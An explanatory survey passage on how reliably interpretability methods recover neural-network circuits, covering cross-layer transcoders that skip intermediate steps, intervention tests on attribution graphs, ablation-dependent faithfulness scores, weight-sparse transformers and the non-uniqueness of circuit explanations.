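For the input a = 1, b = −1, c = −1, d = 1, the first layer gives e = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and f = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0, so a XOR b is true. It also gives g = ReLU(−1 − 1 − 1) = 0 and h = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, so c XOR d is true. The second layer then gives i = ReLU(1 + 0 + 0 + 1 − 1) = 1, so the whole expression is true.

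If d changes to −1, h becomes ReLU(−1 + 1 − 1) = 0 and g stays at 0. The second layer now gives i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, so the expression is false.

The second layer depends entirely on the results of the first. Setting e, f, g and h to zero before they reach the second layer makes i 0 for every input. Lange and colleagues confirmed that cutting this link breaks the network.

### What the cross-layer transcoder learned

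The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, its first-layer features produced the final answer directly, and the CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features.

Only eight of the first-layer features were active, and together they worked as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true. For the input worked through above, one such feature wrote e = 1 and h = 1 to the first layer's output and i = 1 to the second layer's. The other four detected when one of the XORs was false and corrected the outputs.

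For scoring this result, A stands for the inputs, B for the intermediate results (e to h), and C for the final answer. Lange and colleagues also trained per-layer transcoders, which reproduced every output too. The second-layer features in these transcoders took input only from the intermediate results and were active only when both XORs were true.

| | A→B | B→C | A→C | Precision | Recall | Output error |
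|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | Yes | Yes | No | | | |
| Per-layer transcoders | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CLT | Yes | No | Yes | ½ | ½ | 0 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has one true positive, the edge from the inputs to the intermediate results (A→B), one false positive, the edge from the inputs to the answer (A→C), and one false negative, the edge from the intermediate results to the answer (B→C). A→C is false as a direct edge because the inputs affect the answer in the original network only through the intermediate results. Precision and recall are therefore both one half, and even these scores overstate the CLT's accuracy, because each neuron in the network's first layer compares two inputs, whereas the CLT features that recognise true expressions depend on all four.

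The usual coverage scores, replacement and completeness, would not reveal the error. The CLT reproduces both layers perfectly, so error nodes would have no influence in its attribution graph and both scores would be 1. In tractography, goodness of fit can likewise fail to reveal errors.

### Why the shortcut costs so little

The sparsity constraint does little or nothing to discourage a cross-layer transcoder from using a first-layer feature to write to later layers. If training limits only the number of active features, a feature that writes to ten layers counts the same as one that writes to a single layer. In the method from Zhuo and colleagues, which keeps the highest-scoring features across all layers, writing to more layers even raises a feature's score.

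Other CLTs have a penalty that also depends on the length of the vectors a feature writes. The penalty joins these vectors end to end and uses the length of the result. If a feature with activation a writes vectors **w**₁, …, **w**_N to N layers, its cost is roughly

a √(‖**w**₁‖² + … + ‖**w**_N‖²)

If all the vectors have length 1, the penalty is a√N, compared with aN for a separate feature with the same activation in each layer. For nine layers, that is 3a for the shared feature and 9a for the separate ones. Sharing a feature therefore lowers the penalty for representing a concept that persists across layers, which is one purpose of a CLT, but it also lowers the penalty for skipping an intermediate step.

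Shortcuts become less practical as the calculation grows. With two XORs, four features can recognise every true case. With ten XORs joined by ANDs, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 true cases, while the two-step network would need only 21 neurons. Lange and colleagues accept that lookup tables may not be feasible for many computations in language models. But a transcoder can reduce its training loss by learning shortcuts for just the common cases, as Olah's transcoder did when it learned a feature for a frequently repeated input.

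### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Lange and colleagues also looked for signs that CLTs for language models rely too much on early layers. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small, each with about 10,000 features per layer and an average of 12 to 15 active. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers of active features in every layer, even though the team had trained them together in the same way.

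The researchers then made attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B and calculated how much of the positive contribution to the most likely output came from each layer's features. With per-layer transcoders, the cumulative share rose fairly steadily from layer to layer. With a CLT, almost all of it came from the first two layers. The prompts included memorised text, hand-written examples and random sentences from the internet. (The researchers give the number of prompts as 60 in one place and 45 in another.)

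Skipped steps would produce this pattern, but there are other explanations. Per-layer transcoders represent a persistent concept again in every layer, so they attribute to later features some of the influence that a CLT would attribute to a single early one. Even a faithful CLT would therefore put more weight on early layers. The two types of transcoder for Gemma 2 also came from different developers, so the comparison may reflect other differences in training. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* itself calls the evidence from language models preliminary.

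The imbalance is less extreme in the larger CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. Layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features, more than expected given how easy it was to reconstruct, and the last layer averaged only 0.9. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to features being penalized little for writing to later layers. But the number of active features peaked at 14.4 in layer 16, and from layer 5 to layer 27 it closely followed how hard each layer was to reconstruct. Most of the CLT's features were therefore not concentrated in the first layers, although these counts can't show whether it skipped any steps.

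*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined the weights of CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it tended to resemble any single neuron in its own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. This is another sign that some cross-layer connections may have no counterpart in the model, but it isn't conclusive because a genuine feature can depend on a combination of neurons.

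### Two explanations of one word

In one example, the choice of transcoder changed the conclusion. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a standard software licence, and correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph contains features for forms of the word "sell" and for present-tense verbs in lists, which suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The CLT graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features. It connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply memorised the text.

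Lange and colleagues tested the present-tense features on other text. The features were active at the expected position in 11 of 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features' effect made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and the result was similar on a licence they had invented.

These results make it likely that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms that the CLT graph missed, but they don't show how much that mechanism contributes to the memorised prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this prompt and that the per-layer transcoders could have added a step the model doesn't take.

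### Objections and attempted remedies

One objection to the Boolean test is that a single layer really can compute the expression, so a one-step explanation may be good enough. Lange replies that the purpose of a CLT is to show how the original network solved the task, and that network used two steps. This seems right if the question is whether the network calculates an intermediate result. (Some researchers care only about whether an explanation predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs, which is a different standard.)

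Another reader suggested that the MIT License example might show only that one CLT had failed to learn one feature. Lange replied that the example was meant to show this failure, because the training objective favours CLTs that omit features in the middle layers. The Boolean test supports the claim that this can happen, but one example isn't enough to tell how often it does. Lange and colleagues were working on more examples.

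CLTs also have advantages that may justify the risk. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared several types of transcoder on GPT-2 Small, using 260 prompts, and found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders with a similar number of parameters. But the difference was not dramatic, and the replacement score does not penalise shortcuts. The report also leaves open what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

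Lange and colleagues propose changing the penalty so that it measures the length of a feature's vector in each layer and adds those lengths together. The penalty for writing to nine layers would then be 9a instead of 3a. One researcher who tried this with Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers, and found training harder to tune. The informal experiment didn't test whether the resulting circuits were more faithful.

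Another option is to limit how far a feature can write. In an 80-layer model, allowing each feature to write to only five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, and training would take much less compute. Lange and colleagues had not tested this. The limit might prevent long jumps, but it would not have helped in the Boolean network, where the CLT skipped a step in the next layer.

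Per-layer transcoders avoid this shortcut because their features write to only one layer. They can still be unfaithful, since the transcoder that memorised a repeated input in Olah's test covered only one layer.

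## Can interventions on the model itself serve as its tracer injections?

Interventions on the model can only partly serve as its tracer injections. An intervention on the original network can show that a traced step is wrong even when the replacement model reproduces every output. But researchers usually pick the features they change from the circuit they are testing, and they also choose the layer, the strength and the replacement values. These choices can determine the result. Interventions are therefore good evidence that particular components matter, but they don't provide complete ground truth.

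### How independent is the evidence?

A tracer injection is a strong check on tractography because nerve cells carry the dye along their axons whatever the scan shows. An intervention has a similar advantage over a replacement model because the researcher changes an activation and the original network's layers compute the effects.

For example, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines a transcoder's graph for a Boolean network. If the graph were accurate, blocking the intermediate results would not affect the answer, but blocking them breaks the real network.

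In that network, the researchers knew which neurons held the intermediate results. In a language model they usually don't, so they rely on the transcoder's features to decide what to change and which effects to measure. If the transcoder has no feature for an important step, they may never test that step. An anatomist, by contrast, can inject tracer at any site and may find axons where tractography traced no streamline.

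Tracing circuits through the network's own neurons reduces this dependence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and traces circuits through those neurons. Intervening on a neuron requires no trained substitute, although someone still has to work out what the neuron does.

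Circuits found by patching have a different problem, because the search has already used interventions on the original network. If a method scores each edge separately, a later test that removes every edge outside the circuit at once adds new information. But ACDC and mask-learning methods already measure joint removal while they search, so a good score on the same prompts shows mainly that the search worked. New prompts or a different type of ablation give a more independent test, as the second injection site did in the IronTract challenge.

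### How well do attribution graphs predict interventions?

A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, and a change in an early layer already alters the later ones, so adding the feature's vectors layer by layer could count its effect twice. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues calculated the changed MLP outputs in advance, held them fixed over a range of layers, and let the model run normally after that. They also kept the attention patterns at their original values.

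When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its attribution graph had separate paths for the approximate size of the sum and for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the right tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which path would change, but not the exact result.

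The researchers also ran a broader test on 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph, over three layers starting at the feature's own, and measured the relative change in the features downstream. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features, so the graphs are fairly good at ranking how strongly one feature affects another. But both measures ignore sign, so the correlation doesn't show whether the graphs distinguish promotion from suppression.

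Another test compared the local replacement model with the original as a whole. The researchers made the same change in both models and compared the resulting changes in the residual stream. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other. If both changes have length 1, their squared difference is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

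The original model's response therefore points mostly in the predicted direction, but the error is substantial even after one layer.

The errors compound over later layers, so the predicted direction gradually gets worse and the predicted size can become badly wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the model's activations better. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the errors arise partly because the local replacement model does not recalculate the factors that rescale activations. The effects a graph predicts over the next few layers therefore have reasonable support, but a long chain from an early feature to the output needs its own test.

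### Why the case studies are easy tests to pass

Intervention results in published case studies usually agree with the graphs, which is surprising if the errors grow so quickly. This may be partly because the tests are lenient. Ameisen and colleagues themselves call this validation "very coarse".

A direct edge is almost certain to pass an intervention test if attention is frozen. In the earlier invented example, a "Dallas" feature contributes 2.6 to the input of a "Texas" feature. If a researcher removes what "Dallas" writes and holds everything else fixed up to the layer of "Texas", the input to "Texas" must fall by 2.6, because the intervention repeats the calculation that produced the edge. It is more informative to test whether the features after "Texas" change as the graph predicts.

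The researchers also usually changed groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect on other groups. Suppose a graph predicts that an intervention will lower three features by 3, 2 and 1. If the changes are instead −6, +1 and 0, the group total still falls, so the test counts as a success even though every prediction was wrong.

Choosing the layer after seeing the results makes the test weaker still. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect. They had a reason to try several, since no single range captures everything a cross-layer feature does. But suppose an irrelevant intervention has a 10% chance of looking effective in any one range. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one looks effective is

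1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

Neighbouring ranges give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but picking the best one still exaggerates the effect.

Researchers can also adjust the strength of an intervention. In the acronym example, reversing the activation of the group that promotes a second letter "A" had only a minor effect on the output. The effect became clear when the researchers set the activation to −5 times its original value. A weak effect is not surprising, since the group contains a single feature with an indirect influence. Still, a test is hard to fail if researchers can increase the strength until the output changes.

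In a stricter test, researchers would choose the features, layers and intervention strength in advance, include features that are unimportant in the graph, and predict the size of each effect. The 20-prompt experiment comes closer to this because it ablated every feature over a fixed range of layers. Its correlation of 0.72 is better general evidence for attribution graphs than a collection of successful case studies.

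### What else an intervention changes

A tracer marks axons without rerouting them. An intervention alters the network, and the researcher then measures how the altered network behaves.

Setting an activation to zero or adding noise can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. If performance collapses, the cause may be these unfamiliar inputs rather than the loss of the component's function. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value from another prompt, keeps the network closer to its normal state but preserves any information that is the same in every prompt, such as the token positions in the fraction-of-"x" program. The correct next word in every "John and Mary" prompt is a name, so only a zeroing test requires the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name.

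Other components may also compensate for an intervention. Ameisen and colleagues note that features inactive before an intervention could become active and dampen its effect. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that the altered component was doing nothing.

The choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. Researchers found the "John and Mary" circuit by hand and reported that it recovered 87% of the gap between the two names' logits when they replaced everything outside it with average values, treating each token position separately. In 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* reported that ablating edges instead of whole components raised the score, while ablating every token position lowered it. Replacing activations with values from another prompt generally gave lower scores than using averages.

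The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. The combination that best matched the original hypothesis, with specific edges at specific positions, had a median well above 100%, meaning that this circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

Even the order of averaging changes the score. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Averaging the gaps first gives 2/2.25, or 89%, while averaging the per-prompt percentages gives (75% + 200%)/2, or 138%. The real scores also varied widely between prompts, so a circuit can fail on many prompts and still have a good average.

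Causal scrubbing, a stricter approach from 2022, can test every path from input to output separately. This is often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Hand-analysed circuits as an atlas

Researchers have worked out a few circuits by hand, mostly in GPT-2 Small and smaller transformers. Others have used these circuits much as tractography researchers use a tracer atlas, judging a new method by how many of the same components it finds.

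Earlier work had found that EAP's circuits shared most of their components with hand-found ones. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed that this overlap does not guarantee that a circuit recovers the model's performance. The paper introduced EAP-IG and compared it with plain EAP on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. On the "John and Mary" task, EAP's circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 80%.

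The failure was worse on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits recovered none of the behaviour until the edge limit reached 1,000, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low, and the task depends on that edge. A count of shared components gives such an edge the same weight as any other.

Hanna and colleagues also ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Overlap correlated with performance across pairs of tasks (0.86), but moderate overlap predicted little about performance. For example, one task is to name the country for a given capital, and another is to name a category, such as "gems" for diamonds. Of all the components in either task's circuit, 58% were in both. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

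Faithfulness can also miss errors, because a circuit can score well by leaving out components that reduce performance. Hanna and colleagues suspect this happened with one category-task circuit that outperformed the circuits found by exact patching.

The atlas itself also contains errors. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict statistical tests to two compiled circuits and four hand-found ones:

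- The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The probability must lie within 0.1 of one half.
- The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining network's scores still depend statistically on the full model's scores. If they do, some of the relevant information lies outside the circuit.
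- The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. It compares the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

The induction circuit repeats a sequence from earlier in the text, and the docstring circuit completes Python documentation.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
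| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| "John and Mary" | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits passed every test, which suggests that the tests are reasonable, but the two hand-found circuits in GPT-2 Small failed them all. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the edges from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the "John and Mary" circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A method that correctly left out these edges would have lower recall when scored against the hand-found circuits.

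The circuits found by hand were still far better than chance. Both GPT-2 Small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing the same number of edges from elsewhere in the network.

However, the effect of removing a circuit can be misleading. For both GPT-2 Small circuits, replacing the circuit's edges with values from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing every edge in the model. This pattern disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the edges to zero instead. They conclude that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

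Hand-found circuits are therefore useful for checking that a new method finds the main components for a few well-studied tasks, but much less useful for counting false edges. Researchers found these circuits largely by patching, so a patching-based method may agree with them because both make the same mistakes. Dissection has a similar weakness as a check on tractography.

### Models that are easier to check

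Researchers can train a model whose circuits are easier to verify instead of improving the tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few enough connections for a person to inspect directly.

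The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one. To find it, they learned a mask over individual neurons and channels, and replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value over the training data. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same overall performance. Removing a circuit from the intact network severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

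One circuit closes a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another indicates whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four central components have only 41 edges in the whole network, including these 9, so researchers can check nearly all their other connections.

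*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in dense models.

The researchers tested their account of another circuit without changing anything inside the model. To decide whether to close one bracket or two, this circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. If that is right, a very long nested list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete, unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score after pruning, because the network was intact and the inputs were new.

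### When pruning invents a circuit

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work using children's stories. Weight-sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but pruning could find circuits that the model didn't use. In one test, Drori used pruning to look for a circuit that would continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this nonsensical task with more than 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

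Cancellation can explain how this is possible. Suppose four components change the score for a nonsense answer by +4, +2, −3 and −3. The changes sum to zero, but removing the two negative components leaves +6, so the pruned network can do something that the original cannot. Rescaling may also contribute, because pruning shrinks the activations and the final layer then magnifies what is left. When Drori kept the original scaling factors, the circuits needed to be much larger.

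Pruning also found shortcuts in a task that the original model could do. The task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could solve these by choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's gender. Many of the pruned circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such prompts.

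Drori mostly set removed activations to zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages, so the criticism may not apply equally to their circuits. Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful results but required about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". The quotation-mark and bracket circuits also have support beyond their pruning scores, because the researchers checked them by hand and, for the brackets, predicted new mistakes.

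A reader of Drori's post suggested removing random or deliberately difficult subsets of the components outside a circuit, instead of always removing all of them. A real circuit should keep working no matter which outside components remain, whereas one that depends on a convenient cancellation should often fail. Anders and Garriga-Alonso used a similar idea when they planted circuits.

Weight-sparse models also need far more computation than dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues estimate 100 to 1,000 times as much, and do not expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models. Like the phantoms used in tractography, they are substitutes that are easier to check than the real target, but their circuits are learned in training rather than designed.

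Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and transferred the change to the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task worked less well, and the researchers describe both results as preliminary.

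## What counts as the true circuit when several fit the model?

A network has one true circuit for a task only if researchers specify what the circuit is made of, which inputs it covers, how they remove everything else and how small it has to be. Even then, several circuits can pass the same test. This is the main difference from tractography, where an axon either joins two regions or doesn't, whether or not a scan can detect it. Anatomists choose where to draw the border between two regions, but the axon's path doesn't depend on their choice. In a neural network, researchers already know every connection and want to find out which ones matter for a task, and the answer depends on how they define and test the circuit.

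### Two circuits for one function

Suppose a small network takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to compute a XOR b. It has four hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

The output is y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2h₄, and the network answers "true" if y is at least 1.

| a, b | h₁ + h₂ | h₃ − 2h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |
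| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | True |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

Neurons h₁ and h₂ still give the right answer every time when a researcher sets h₃ and h₄ to zero, and h₃ and h₄ do the same when h₁ and h₂ are set to zero. The two circuits share no hidden neurons and suggest different algorithms. h₁ and h₂ check for "a without b" and "b without a", while h₃ and h₄ check for "at least one, but not both".

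Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both have two neurons. Changing the test does change the result:

- If the data never include the input (1, 1), h₃ is enough by itself.
- If the size limit is three neurons, three more circuits pass.
- If the researcher treats the whole hidden layer as one unit, there is only one circuit.
- If the researcher replaces the removed neurons with their values from another input, neither pair passes. On the input (0, 0), for example, h₁ + h₂ is 0, but h₃ and h₄ might carry values from (1, 0), which add 1 and make the answer "true". Only all four neurons together pass this test.

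### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning only one explanation meets a given set of standards. An explanation here is an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs.

In one experiment, a network learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. When researchers ran its possible subnetworks separately, 85 gave perfect answers. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

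They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could represent their intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping activations between inputs, as in interchange intervention training, and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The explanations are less different than the number of interpretations suggests. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations, and the first two differ only in the last gate. That gate computes "not P" in one and "Q and not P" in the other, where P and Q are the outputs of the two gates before it. These give different results only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in that circuit. But the 85 circuits are different subnetworks, so labelling is only part of the problem.

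Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. None of the networks had only one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

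In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so this is weak evidence about large models.

Without a size requirement, anyone can produce another faithful circuit by adding a variable that has no effect on the output. Requiring the smallest circuit would rule out many alternatives, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that finding it is computationally intractable in general. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that having one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

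### Do different circuits do the same thing?

Language models are too large for an exhaustive search, but researchers can repeat a search and compare the results. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they ran separate searches with words from each of four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. They ran each search three times, with new examples each time, which gave 75 circuits.

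The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. In the largest model, it averaged 0.385 for pairs of circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for pairs from different bands. Repeating the search therefore changed the circuit almost as much as changing the words did.

The differences had little effect on performance. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance.

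Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. ACDC removes edges one at a time, so if either of two edges can do a job, a small difference in the data may determine which one stays. This doesn't prove that the model has several independent routes, and the researchers say they would need to ablate several circuits together to find out.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, found much larger differences by varying the analysis itself. The study ran 15,840 combinations of search objective, ablation, score, size threshold and other settings on the "John and Mary" task in GPT-2 Small. About half produced a circuit that met the study's threshold rule. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

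Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers contributed most and how widely the contributions were spread. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time, and the two most common statements differed on whether the early or the late layers contributed most. Much of this variation came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits of the same size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits, so the searches found some real structure.

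Mahale disputes that these circuits are interchangeable. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two studies probably disagree because they compared different kinds of circuits. Nearly all the circuits that Makou and colleagues found kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, whereas Mahale included very small circuits that were right only about half the time. Circuits that pass the same demanding test may be interchangeable even if circuits from very different tests are not. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's larger and more accurate circuits, so the inaccurate circuits may not fully explain the disagreement.

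Yavuz (2026) provides further evidence for alternative routes in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, testing every subset of the 12 neurons chosen for each question. The questions had two steps, such as from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone ("France") and counted a success when this made the model rank "France" above "Paris".

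Changing all 12 neurons altered the answer in 28 cases across three small language models. In 17 of these, changing either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results. These results don't show that the model normally relies on both subsets.

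### How units, inputs and tests change the circuit

A circuit made of large components and one made of neurons can have opposite strengths. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared the two on six tasks in five models, finding a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task. At the component level, a median of 89% of each circuit consisted of attention heads and MLPs that recurred in at least half of the examples. At the neuron level, the figure was 4%.

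But the component circuits weren't specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. For neuron circuits, the difference was 29 points. Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in a preliminary test on one model.

The circuit found also depended on the search method. Component circuits that two methods found for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while those that one of the methods, EAP-IG, found for different tasks had an index of 0.56.

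A circuit can also combine different mechanisms because researchers put tasks that use them in the same data set. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with prompts that list the object in each box and have the model name the contents of one. They then measured the behavioural faithfulness of the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

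| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored well on both tasks, but 98% of its edges came from the two separate circuits. Someone who saw only its scores might have taken it for a single mechanism.

The same thing may happen within what people consider one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as sentences with two people and sentences with three. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in seven, neither did. They propose grouping examples by which edges seem important before searching for circuits. This separated the variants in all seven of the clearest cases, but was less reliable in the others.

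Yavuz also shows that the choice of ablation can change the conclusion. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a small model reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while replacing their activations with values from other questions about capitals had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model needed that constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about a particular city.

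Choosing the smallest circuit that passes a test can sometimes leave only one candidate. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer to the "John and Mary" task. A set passed if replacing its activations with those from another prompt usually made the model give that prompt's answer. In each of five models that differed only in their random starting weights, exactly one pair of heads passed. GPT-2 Small, which has the same architecture, needed three heads. At a success threshold of 0.95, some of the five models also needed three. So the smallest circuit can be unique for a given model and test, but it may change with the threshold.

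### Three views of faithfulness

Researchers disagree about which of these differences matter because they want different things from a circuit.

On the strictest view, a faithful circuit must follow the steps the model actually takes. Repeated addition and long multiplication give the same product for every pair of whole numbers, so a circuit's correct predictions, even on new inputs, can't show which method the model uses.

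Looking inside the model sometimes can. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback connections and one without, whose outputs had exactly the same statistics after a fixed delay. No number of tests of those outputs could tell them apart, but recordings from one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. They also show that an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism only if it can distinguish the actual mechanism from every mechanism that would make the claim false. The average number of trials it needs is at least

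ln(1/α) / D*

where α is the accepted risk of a false claim and D* is the information each trial gives against the closest alternative. If α is 0.05 and D* is 0.01, the minimum is about 300 trials. If D* is 0, no number is enough.

He and colleagues used this approach to confirm 220 of 223 claims in seven language models. But a claim such as "some set of at most two heads carries the answer" can be true of several sets, so confirming it doesn't identify a unique circuit.

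Under the strict view, ground truth can be either a mechanism known from how the model was built or a description that correctly predicts the effects of changing the model's internal steps. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring the description to account for everything it leaves out. Neither pair of neurons in the four-neuron XOR network would then qualify as the whole mechanism, because the output adds the two pairs together.

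A more pragmatic view is that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions of the model's outputs on new inputs. Those outputs are then the ground truth, and researchers can collect as many as they like. Méloux and colleagues describe a slightly broader version, in which an explanation must also help people control the model.

This is more demanding than it may seem. In the XOR network, both pairs are perfect on inputs of 0 and 1, but they disagree on other numbers:

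| a, b | h₁ and h₂ only | h₃ and h₄ only | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | False | True | True |
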